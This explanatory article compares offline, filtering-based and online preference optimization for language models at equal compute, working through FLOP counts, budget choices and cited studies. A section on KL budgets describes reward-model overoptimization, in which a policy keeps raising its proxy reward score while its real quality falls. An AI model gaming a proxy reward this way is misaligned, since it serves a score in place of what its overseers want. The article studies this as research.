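# Comparing offline, filtering-based and online preference optimization at equal compute

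## The three families of methods and what a claim of parity says

Preference optimization trains a language model to give responses more like the ones people prefer. It comes late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used for the first release of ChatGPT. In its classic version, the model writes responses, a second model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

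That loop takes a lot of compute, meaning arithmetic on the hardware, and researchers have proposed replacements that need less. Offline methods train on a fixed set of responses collected beforehand. Filtering-based methods sample several responses to each prompt, keep the best and train the model to imitate them. Online methods, including the classic loop, keep sampling new responses from the model as it changes. Papers on offline and filtering-based methods often report that these methods do as well as online training. Such a parity claim is hard to judge without knowing how much compute each side used.

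### Preferences, rewards and the objective

Preference data consist of prompts, two or more responses to each, and a label showing which response a judge preferred. In the classic pipeline, human labelers rank four to nine responses per prompt (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*), and nine ranked responses yield 36 pairs. The judge can also be a language model, and the responses can come from models other than the one in training. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, for example, the preferred responses came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Generating all of this text took compute, even if later users can download it for free.

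A reward model is trained on these labels to score responses. Developers usually start from a copy of the instruction-tuned model, add a layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for response y to prompt x, and train it to rate preferred responses higher. They usually relate scores to preferences with the Bradley-Terry model, in which a judge prefers a response with score r₁ to one with score r₂ with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when the first is higher by 2. In mathematics and programming, a verifier that checks the answer can replace the reward model.

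Scores of this kind are trustworthy only on text similar to what the reward model learned from. For that reason most methods also use a reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference optimization, and penalize movement away from it. The KL-regularized objective expresses the trade:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

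The policy π is the language model in training, treated as a distribution over responses to a prompt. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, and it measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref. A larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref, which leaves less room to increase reward.

### One training step, method by method

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reward model by algebra. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result: the policy that maximizes the objective above is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, with y_w the preferred response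 and y_l the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected response by 5, the bracket becomes 1 and the loss falls to about 0.31.

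A step of standard, offline DPO trains on one prompt and its two stored responses, without generating any new ones. The policy and the reference model each compute the probability of both responses, but only the policy is updated. Lambert points out that one can run the reference model over the whole dataset in advance and store its output, so that only the policy has to be in memory during training.

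In filtered fine-tuning, also called rejection sampling or rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the policy trains on the highest-scoring ones with the ordinary supervised loss. It needs neither a reference model nor a second trainable network. According to Lambert, successful implementations draw 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. His smaller worked example has five prompts with four responses each, so the reward model scores twenty responses, and training uses five. Taking the best response to each prompt covers all five prompts, while taking the five highest scores overall selects two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth.

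Some versions sample once from the starting model, which makes them offline by the definition above. Others, including *RAFT* (2023), sample a new batch from the updated policy after each round of fine-tuning. Both kinds use about as much compute for generation as online training does, and about as much for training as supervised learning does. *Back to Basics* (2024) counts the discarded responses as a major drawback, because generating them uses compute and the policy learns nothing from them.

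The same selection can be used without training. Best-of-n means drawing n responses to a prompt and returning the one the reward model scores highest. A company can do this while serving users, in which case the model's weights never change and every prompt requires n generations and n scorings. It can also apply best-of-n once, to choose training data, and so train the policy to produce in one attempt a response similar to the one best-of-n would select. *RAFT* interprets filtered fine-tuning this way.

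The DPO loss doesn't require old data. Iterative DPO alternates between sampling a large batch from the latest policy and training on it for many steps. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), each round began with 16 responses per prompt, and the model from one round generated the responses for the next. Online DPO shortens each round to a single training step. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sample two responses from the current policy and ask another language model which is better. The recipe in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) samples K responses, scores them all with a reward model, and trains only on the pair made of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

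Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, put these variants on one scale using a parameter s, the number of updates between refreshes of the copy of the policy that generates responses. Training is online at s = 1 and offline at s = ∞, and they also tested s = 5, 10 and 100. A larger s lets the generating machines process all the prompts for an interval in parallel without waiting for the trainer. This saves time more than computation, because the number of responses per prompt stays the same.

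Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in early RLHF systems, uses four models: policy, reference, reward and value. The policy generates rollouts, which are complete responses sampled during training, usually one per prompt. The reward model scores each rollout, and the reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty, which PPO subtracts token by token. The value model, usually another copy of the language model, predicts the remaining reward at each token. The advantage is the difference between the outcome and this prediction. An update makes tokens with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set ratio, often 20%, in the favored direction. This lets PPO reuse a batch of rollouts for several updates. Each update trains both the policy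 and the value model.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model and compares responses with one another. The policy draws G rollouts for a prompt, G being the group size, and the advantage of the i-th is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. It trains on all eight. The original version makes one update per batch and includes a KL term, which requires a reference model. Wang and colleagues list recent systems that omit the KL term, including Olmo 3 and Mistral's Magistral. Those systems can run with only the policy and a source of reward.

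When all eight answers in a group are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the compute spent on that prompt teaches the policy nothing. The same happens in online DPO with a verifier, because it cannot pair a right answer with a wrong one. In a run on mixed data, Lanchantin and colleagues skipped roughly half of the mathematics prompts in each batch for this reason, after the policy had answered them and the verifier had checked the answers.

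### What 1,000 steps can hide

Suppose two teams each train for 1,000 steps, with one prompt per step, and reach the same score. The table gives the number of responses that pass through each stage, excluding any generated before training.

| Method | Models in use | Generated and scored | Trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | policy, reference | 0 | 2,000 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, best of 8 | policy, reward | 8,000 | 1,000 |
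| Online DPO, 2 candidates | policy, reference, judge | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Iterative or online DPO, 8 candidates | policy, reference, reward | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| PPO, 1 rollout per prompt | policy, reference, reward, value | 1,000 | 1,000, several times each |
| GRPO, group size 8 | policy, reward, usually reference | 8,000 | 8,000 |

With responses of 500 tokens, the GRPO run generates four million tokens and offline DPO generates none. A model can process all the tokens of a stored response in a single pass, but it has to generate a new response one token at a time. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) derives the resulting order of computational demand: PPO is the most demanding, GRPO removes the value model but keeps the slow sequential generation, and DPO has no generation inside its training loop. Methods that are "equal after 1,000 steps"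 can therefore differ greatly in the compute they use, and the step count doesn't show by how much.

Training time is also an unreliable measure of compute. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) splits each method's A100 GPU hours into generation, scoring and training. Its own method, DMAPO, selects preference data by agreement among several evaluators. DMAPO trains for 0.6 hours, compared with 2.0 for ordinary DPO, but generation adds 6.4 hours and scoring 6.8, for a total of 13.8. It therefore takes less than a third as long as DPO to train, but nearly seven times as long in total. The table understates DPO's total, since it includes no time for generating or labeling the pairs that DPO trained on. DMAPO's generated and scored data can also be reused for more than one training run.

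### Three things parity can mean

The weakest claim of parity is that two methods reach equal final quality, whatever resources each used. Lanchantin and colleagues compare final scores in this way when they report similar performance for online DPO and GRPO. To support the claim, a study has to tune both methods, train each until further training stops helping, and measure precisely enough to rule out a gap that would matter, because failing to find a difference is not enough. On AMC23, a set of competition problems and one of the three mathematics tests Lanchantin and colleagues use, the scores have standard errors of about five points, so the comparison could easily miss a real gap of that size.

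Equal quality at equal compute is a different claim. Testing it requires giving every method the same total compute and stating what that total includes. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) partly meets this standard. It compares GRPO with filtered fine-tuning on the same prompts and with the same verifier, and on two of its prompt sets with the same number of rollouts. GRPO performed better. The researchers committed to their hypotheses and success criterion before any training run, but added the equal-rollout comparisons after seeing test results. Equal rollouts largely equalize the compute spent on generation but not on training, because GRPO updates on both right and wrong answers, while filtered fine-tuning updates only on the answers it keeps, perhaps more than once. A match at one compute budget also may not hold at others, since a method that is ahead early can fall behind later.

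The parity claim that matters most in practice is that one method matches another's quality with less compute. The abstract of the original DPO paper can be read this way, since it reports that DPO "matches or improves" response quality in summarization and single-turn dialogue and calls the method computationally lightweight, but it gives no compute figures for DPO or the methods it was compared with. A proper test would fix a target quality and find the least compute each method needs to reach it. This includes trying smaller groups or earlier stopping for the online method, because otherwise the comparison could count compute that the online method didn't need.

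*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports both accuracy and compute on grade-school mathematics problems. For a model of 0.5 billion parameters, an online variant of GRPO scored slightly below the best offline methods and used 46 times as much compute. This is good evidence for offline methods at this size, although the online method might have reached the same score with less compute. At 1.5 billion parameters, the online method reached 58.0%, against 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning, but took about six times the wall-clock time. Testing whether the two would tie at equal compute would require either a supervised run with six times the budget or an online run with a sixth of it.

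## Deciding which costs to charge and which budget to hold equal

Whether two methods use equal compute depends on which computations are counted. Offline DPO takes little compute for someone who downloads the preference pairs, but a lot for someone who must first generate them with a large model. The same problem arises with an online method's reward model. Some published FLOP counts include this earlier compute and others leave it out, even when they use the same arithmetic.

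Much of the disagreement comes from mixing two questions. The first is how much compute it takes to produce a model from nothing, which should include every step. The second is what to train next, which should count only the compute that the decision can still change. A lab that will use the same dataset or reward model for several runs falls between the two, and can count a share of the compute used to make it toward each run.

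### Six costs that a comparison can include or leave out

The amounts below are in units of NT, the number of model parameters times the number of response tokens. A forward pass over a response takes about 2NT FLOPs, and a training pass takes about 6NT.

Online RLHF and filtered fine-tuning need a reward model or a verifier, and DPO needs neither. Suppose the reward model is as large as the policy and trains for one pass on the same pairs that DPO uses. Training it takes 12NT of compute per pair. DPO takes 16NT per pair: 12NT to train the policy on two responses and 4NT to run the reference model over them. An online run that trains its own reward model therefore uses three quarters of DPO's budget before generating its first rollout. A team that would train the reward model only for this run should count all of that compute. A team that downloads one can count none, and a team that plans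 ten runs with it can count a tenth toward each, or 7.5% of the DPO run's compute. The more of the reward model's training compute is counted, the more the comparison favors offline DPO over the online and filtering methods.

The cost of preference labels cancels out when both methods learn from the same labels, but when DPO uses human judgments and GRPO uses a verifier, charging for labels favors GRPO. A human label costs money but uses no FLOPs, so a FLOP budget omits it, while a label from a judge model takes at least a forward pass. Singhal and Huang (2026), in *AERO*, call the cost of acquiring labels the dominant bottleneck in alignment. Their algorithm sends the labeler only the prompts on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, and uses the ensemble to label the rest. When labels are a team's main bottleneck, a comparison in FLOPs alone omits the largest cost. Labels that a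 team already owns are a past cost, and the cost of a dataset used in several runs can be spread over those runs.

Counting the compute used to generate responses with another model matters most for offline methods. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) counts both the FLOPs that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model used to generate the offline data and the FLOPs used to train the 8-billion-parameter student. By the usual approximation, generation takes 140 billion FLOPs per token and training takes 48 billion, so leaving out generation would miss about three quarters of the total.

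*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) does the reverse. It counts 8NT for each rollout from the 7-billion-parameter policy, but only the 6NT of training for an expert solution that came with the dataset. Training on a 4,200-token solution takes 1.76 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. If a 70-billion-parameter model had written the solution, counting its generation would add 5.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, more than quadrupling the total. Neither count includes the training of the model that wrote the data.

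Both choices are defensible. Anyone who repeats the web-agent recipe on new tasks has to run the larger model again. But when hundreds of teams use a public dataset, each team's share of the compute that produced it is so small that counting it is nearly the same as ignoring it.

The case for charging is stronger for discarded samples, because a method that selects its data has to generate the samples it rejects. In filtered fine-tuning with eight responses per prompt and a reward model the size of the policy, generation takes 16NT, scoring 16NT and training on the winner 6NT, for a total of 38NT. Counting generation and scoring only for the winner gives 10NT. The gap is larger on harder problems, where more attempts fail. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which trains on stored correct solutions to hard problems, counts the compute for every attempt at a problem up to the first success. If one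 attempt in fifty succeeds, generating the attempts takes about 100NT, compared with 6NT for a training pass over the solution.

Online methods discard samples too. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the open models of that name, a common technique called dynamic sampling, which replaces groups in which every rollout earns the same reward, would have generated rollouts for three times as many prompts as each training batch used. Excluding the compute used to generate rejected samples makes sense only when the samples exist for another reason, such as an earlier evaluation or logs from a deployed model. Dividing that compute among several runs makes sense when they share one pool of samples. Excluding it favors filtered fine-tuning most.

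Published totals omit tuning runs more often than any other cost. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours for its reinforcement learning run, but its figures exclude tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations (runs that remove one component to measure its effect). The excluded part can be large. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts more than 80 million rollouts in twelve production jobs, and more than 100 million with trial runs and a further training stage included. All the experiments in *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) together took about 80,000 GPU-hours, or nearly five weeks of continuous use of its 96-GPU cluster.

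A team that has to find its own settings should count the compute used in the search. A team that copies a published recipe can leave the original search out, and one that expects to reuse its settings in later runs can divide the search compute across all the runs. Leaving out tuning favors whichever method needed more of it, and readers usually can't tell from the paper which method that was.

A comparison can leave out serving compute when both methods produce a policy that answers each prompt once and at similar length, because serving then takes about the same compute for both. Leaving it out favors best-of-n, which generates and scores n responses for every user prompt. For a trained policy, training happens once, and its compute is spread over all the prompts the policy will serve.

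A comparison has to apply the same rule to both methods. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter policy can be trained in two ways. Offline DPO uses pairs written by a 70-billion-parameter model. Online DPO uses the same number of prompts, samples two responses to each, and scores them with an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 70-billion-parameter model's pairs. The table gives the compute per prompt in units of NT, where N is the size of the policy, and excludes labels.

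| Past costs included | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 24 |
| Reward-model training only | 16 | 36 |
| Inherited responses, for offline DPO only | 51 | 24 |
| Both, for every method that depends on them | 51 | 71 |

The two middle rows can mislead because they count costs inconsistently. Using accurate numbers from the same two runs, they can make offline DPO appear to cost less than half as much as online DPO or more than twice as much. In the consistent rows, it costs 67% and 72% as much. A careful study reports both consistent totals, one with only new spending and one with everything included. If the methods rank the same way under both, readers don't need to decide whether past costs should count.

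### What each budget holds equal

After settling the list of costs, a study still has to choose the quantity that both methods get in equal amounts.

| Budget | Question it answers | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | Which method gets more quality from the same arithmetic? | Time, hardware use, human labels |
| GPU-hours | Which gets more from the same amount of rented hardware? | Arithmetic, time to finish, labels |
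| Elapsed time | Which gives the better model by a deadline? | Number of GPUs, arithmetic, labels |
| Rollouts | Which learns more from the same number of sampled responses? | Response length, scoring, training |
| Labels | Which learns more from the same number of judgments? | All compute |
| KL divergence | Which gains more quality for the same movement away from the starting model? | Every cost |

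These budgets are not interchangeable, because a method can generate fewer tokens and still take longer. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of ways to make rollouts more efficient. Among the 80 methods they compare, the reported gains are only in speed for 50, only in learning per rollout for 17, and in both for 12.

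An equal rollout budget can mean equal training or equal generation. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) describes a method that samples a pilot round of rollouts and then decides where to sample more. One of its experiments equalizes training by fixing the number of rollouts used for it at 64 per prompt. Another equalizes generation by fixing the total number of rollouts sampled in a step at 12,288, so the number used for training varies.

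FLOP budgets have the same weakness. *Neural Thickets* (2026) counts 8NT per response for GRPO, which covers a forward pass of the policy, a forward pass of the reference model and a backward pass. The formula has no separate term for generating the response, and adding one brings the total to 10NT. A GRPO run matched to another method by the shorter formula would therefore use a quarter more compute than its nominal budget.

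### Equal KL, and the comparison by Tang and colleagues

KL divergence looks out of place in this list, since nobody pays for it. It became a budget through research on overoptimization, in which a policy keeps raising its reward-model score while its real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more judgments than they could buy from people, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels, and the researchers then optimized against the proxies with PPO or with best-of-n while tracking the gold score. With d the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R followed these curves, where α and β are constants fitted separately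 for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Both curves rise, peak and fall as KL increases. This shared shape makes KL a useful horizontal axis, and Gao and colleagues describe KL as "a resource to be spent". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar offline methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

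But Gao and colleagues also warned against using KL to compare how much different algorithms have optimized. PPO's KL from the starting policy was much larger than best-of-n's for the same gain. A change unrelated to reward can increase KL without improving anything, and a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter behavior while adding little KL.

KL is not a reliable measure of compute either. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000, the largest value tested. Going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples takes 60 times as much generation compute but raises KL only 1.7 times. In PPO without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the compute would roughly quadruple it. No fixed conversion between KL and FLOPs holds for both methods, or even throughout a single run.

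In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) asked whether alignment needs online training. They acknowledged that online algorithms tend to use more compute, because they sample responses and train an extra model. But they chose not to prioritize compute in the comparison and held KL equal instead. They used the same loss online and offline, so the main difference was where the responses came from. That loss was IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' log-ratios toward a fixed target.

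The setup followed Gao and colleagues. A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters relabeled four public datasets: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and side-by-side comparisons from Chat Arena. The offline policy trained directly on the relabeled pairs. For the online policy, a proxy preference model was trained on those pairs and used to label new pairs sampled from the policy. The policies and the proxy had 770 million parameters each. The gold model measured quality as a win rate against a fixed baseline policy on 2,048 prompts.

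On all four datasets, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. The online policy was generally ahead at equal KL, and its peak was higher on every dataset. The difference was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two. The offline side had the advantage of pooling results from three learning rates, three regularization strengths and runs of 4,000 and 20,000 steps, while the online side used one setting throughout. However, that setting came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on the summarization task.

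Tang and colleagues then tested explanations for the gap. They trained an offline policy on every pair the online run had generated, in shuffled order. Despite using the same data as the online run, this policy improved little over ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena. Training on pairs from the finished online policy didn't help either, although their quality was much higher. Offline policies were better than online ones at telling preferred responses from rejected ones, but worse at writing good responses. Data close to what the starting policy would write did help, and such data resembles the first stage of an online run. These experiments are good evidence that fresh sampling matters in itself, at least for small models and simulated judges.

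Comparing policies at equal KL doesn't control for compute, because two points at the same KL can come from an early checkpoint of one run and a late checkpoint of another. By the per-prompt count in the table of past costs, an online step would take about 24NT FLOPs and an offline step 16NT. An offline run of 20,000 steps then uses more than three times the compute of the 4,000-step online run, before adding the compute for training the proxy. So it isn't clear that the offline policies did worse because they had too little compute. But Tang and colleagues didn't compare the methods at equal FLOPs, where the online lead could shrink, grow or reverse.

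### Why equal FLOPs take unequal time

A FLOP count doesn't show how much of the arithmetic can run in parallel. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) ranks PPO above GRPO and GRPO above DPO in computational demand, in an analysis that separates work from depth. Work is the total number of operations. Depth is the longest chain of operations that must run one after another, and it sets a minimum running time however many processors are available.

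For a 500-token response, training takes three times as much work as generation. But generating token by token requires about 500 sequential forward passes, while training requires about two sequential passes, one forward and one backward. Responses don't depend on each other, so raising GRPO's group size from one to eight multiplies the work by eight but, given enough hardware, doesn't increase the number of sequential passes in generation.

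Besta and colleagues leave response generation out of DPO's compute count because it happens before the training loop. Their analysis therefore treats the responses as already available.

Generating a response one token at a time is slow because the GPU has to read all of the model's weights from memory for each token. For 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 14 gigabytes, which an A100 GPU reads in 7 milliseconds at about 2 terabytes per second. The arithmetic for that token, about 14 billion FLOPs, would take less than a twentieth of a millisecond at full speed. Generating many responses at once helps because they share each reading of the weights, but the GPU also has to read a separate cache of earlier computations for each response, and the batch shrinks as the short responses finish. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part II*, a report on the training system ROLL Flash,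 cite a case in which the longest responses were more than 20 times the median length, and add that more GPUs don't speed up the decoding itself.

In published measurements, generation takes from about half to over 90% of training time. Gholipour and colleagues timed 60 training steps and found that it took 49% of the time on ordinary workloads and 58% with long reasoning. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports that generation took at least half of GRPO's training time for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four GPUs. *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65% across four algorithms, and *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports more than 68.4% for the classic pipeline with four models. With responses of up to 16,000 tokens, the share reaches 70% in *SortedRL* (2026), and Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements of 85% and, for long outputs, over 90%. Generation is a smaller share of the arithmetic.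 In GRPO with a verifier and no reference model, it is 2NT out of 8NT, or a quarter, and adding a reward model or reference model of the same size lowers the share further.

*Olmo 3* shows how much the ratio of generation to training compute depends on the unit. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, seven machines generated rollouts and two trained on them, so generation took 3.5 times as many machine-hours. The training machines spent about three quarters of their time waiting for data. Counting only the hours when they were busy, the report gives generation about 14 times as much compute as training. In FLOPs, training can take more than generation, because a training pass over a rollout takes three times the arithmetic of generating it. The two would have been equal if the system had generated three rollouts for each one it used.

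Elapsed time also depends on software quality. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *OPPO* that GPUs ran at less than 40% utilization during generation. They rescheduled PPO so that the reward model starts processing a response before it is complete and a few slow responses carry over to the next step. A 7-billion-parameter model then reached the same reward in 2,300 minutes instead of 4,300. In a comparison of DPO and PPO by elapsed time, this rescheduling would have cut PPO's time nearly in half with almost no change to the data the policy learned from.

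Such inefficiency is common. *TIDE* (2026) reports that idle and inefficient GPU use wastes 17 to 40% of the GPU-hours in each step on the workloads it measured. Besta and colleagues caution that generation need not be the bottleneck of a whole system, since finished responses can be scored while longer ones are still being generated. Systems that generate and train simultaneously hide more of the delay, but they train on slightly outdated responses.

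### Choosing the budget by who is asking

A researcher who wants to know which algorithm is more efficient should hold FLOPs equal. The result will remain meaningful when scheduling improves, and others can check the FLOPs from token counts. The study should list generation, scoring and training separately so that readers whose hardware generates slowly can give generation more weight. It should report totals with and without compute that was already spent, and hold KL equal only for questions about how a policy changes.

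A team with fixed hardware should hold elapsed time equal on its own machines, using the best software it can run for each method. *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* used a simple version of this, limiting each run to 40 hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 20 hours for a 4-billion-parameter one, then comparing the best checkpoints within that limit. If every run occupies the same GPUs, equal time also means equal GPU-hours. A team that rents hardware by the hour and has no deadline should hold GPU-hours equal. In either case, the budget should exclude the compute already used to produce downloaded datasets and existing reward models, but include new tuning runs, because they occupy the same machines.

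A team short of labels should fix the number of new judgments and let compute vary within its budget. How it chooses the pairs to label then matters a great deal. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that adaptive selection made clearly better use of limited human effort than random selection. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Its online method drew 16 responses per prompt and requested a judgment on the pair its reward model was most uncertain about. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a baseline that used 200,000.

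A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated those judgments, and the paper's 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation to a million labels. The baseline collected all its labels on responses from the starting model but then trained the policy on fresh samples scored by a reward model, so it isn't offline in the sense that DPO is. Asghari and colleagues didn't match compute, but their description allows a rough count of responses. The online method generated 32 responses per label and the baseline four, which comes to about 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels and 800,000 for 200,000. By that count, the online method used a tenth of the labels without generating more responses in total. But a team that has a fixed supply of labels and uses all of them will generate eight times as many responses with the online method as with the baseline.

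## Counting the floating-point operations of each method

All the totals in NT are based on 2N FLOPs to run one token through a model with N parameters and 6N to train on it. Both figures come from counting multiplications and additions.

### Where 2N and 6N come from

Nearly all of a language model's parameters are in weight matrices. To process a token, the model multiplies a vector by each matrix, which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or two FLOPs. A forward pass through a model with N parameters therefore takes about 2N FLOPs per token, or 16 billion for a model with 8 billion parameters.

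Training adds a backward pass, which computes how the loss would change if each weight changed. For each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass does two of the same size, one to compute the gradient for the weights and one to compute the gradient for the matrix's input, which the previous layer needs. The backward pass takes 4N floating-point operations per token, bringing the total for both passes to 6N. The optimizer also updates each weight once per batch, but this work is negligible when the batch holds many thousands of tokens.

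Generating a token also takes 2N floating-point operations, provided the software keeps a key-value cache, which stores what the attention layers computed for earlier tokens. Only the new token then has to go through the weights. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token, and a 1,000-token response would take about 500 times as much arithmetic.

### When the rule fails

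The rule leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which involve no weights. Besta and colleagues add 2L(S + T)d FLOPs per token for them in a forward pass, where L is the number of layers, d the width of the model, and S and T the lengths of the prompt and the response. With 32 layers and a width of 4,096, typical of an 8-billion-parameter model, this term adds less than 2% to 2N at 1,000 tokens, 26% at 16,000, and 100% at about 61,000.

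If all methods produce responses of similar length, this correction raises their totals by nearly the same factor and hardly affects a comparison. But lengths can diverge during training. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes responses and a larger teacher model scores every token. With an outside teacher, the students' responses grew until they hit the length limit, so each step took more and more compute. A study should therefore log T for each method throughout the run.

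Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their weights, so N is the number of active parameters, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) defines it. A model with 30 billion parameters that uses 3 billion per token needs 6 billion FLOPs to process one token in a forward pass, rather than 60 billion. Liu and colleagues similarly count only parameters that enter a matrix multiplication, which excludes the input embedding table.

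Low-rank adapters, small trainable matrices added to a frozen model, save less compute than their size suggests. The backward pass still carries gradients through all the frozen layers, which takes 2N operations per token, and skips only the 2N for the frozen weights' own gradients. Training therefore takes about 4N operations per token even if the adapter has 1% of the model's parameters.

Padding and activation checkpointing are common, and both add FLOPs that are left out when counting only response tokens. Software that pads every response to a common length also computes on the padding, so responses averaging 250 tokens and padded to 500 take twice the expected FLOPs. Activation checkpointing saves memory by repeating the forward pass during training, which raises training FLOPs per token from 6N to 8N.

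The last exception matters most for preference optimization. A reward model of a different size from the policy takes 2N FLOPs per token, where N is the reward model's own parameter count. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter student takes 17 billion FLOPs per generated token. Distillation from a 32-billion-parameter teacher takes 81 billion, of which 64 billion are for the teacher's single forward pass. *Divergent Paths* (2026), which adds a small encoder to GRPO training, accounts for the extra model carefully. It reports the savings once without counting the encoder's compute and once as if the encoder were as large as the policy, so the true figure lies between the two.

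### What one prompt costs

Each method is a combination of six parts. The floating-point operation counts below are for one response and assume that every model is as large as the policy.

| Part | Cost | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 2NT | Sample the response |
| Reward scoring | 2NT | Run the reward model over it |
| Reference pass | 2NT | Get the reference model's probabilities, for DPO or a KL penalty |
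| Recomputed log-probabilities | 2NT | Get the probabilities under the policy that sampled the response |
| Policy update | 6NT | One training pass |
| Critic | 8NT | One forward pass and one training pass of PPO's value model |

PPO and GRPO compare the current policy's probability for each token with the probability under the policy that generated it. Generation and training usually run on different software, which can give slightly different probabilities for the same weights. Many systems therefore recompute the generating policy's probabilities with the training software, using one forward pass over the finished rollouts before the first update.

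This example uses a policy and a reward model of 8 billion parameters each (N), responses of 1,000 tokens (T) and 60,000 prompts. It ignores prompt tokens, so NT is 8 × 10¹². Offline DPO takes 16NT floating-point operations per stored pair. *When and What to Teach* (2026) gives the equivalent figure of 8N per training token for DPO. It gives 6N for supervised training and for SimPO, a method similar to DPO but without a reference model.

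| Method | Generation | Scoring | Reference | Log-probs | Update | Total per prompt | FLOPs for 60,000 prompts | Passes for the price of one GRPO pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, stored pair | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 16NT | 7.7 × 10¹⁸ | 7.0 |
| PPO, 1 rollout | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6, plus 8 for the critic | 22NT | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 5.1 |
| Online DPO, 2 samples | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 24NT | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 4.7 |
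| Supervised training on the best of 8 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 38NT | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.9 |
| DPO on one pair chosen from 8 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 48NT | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 |
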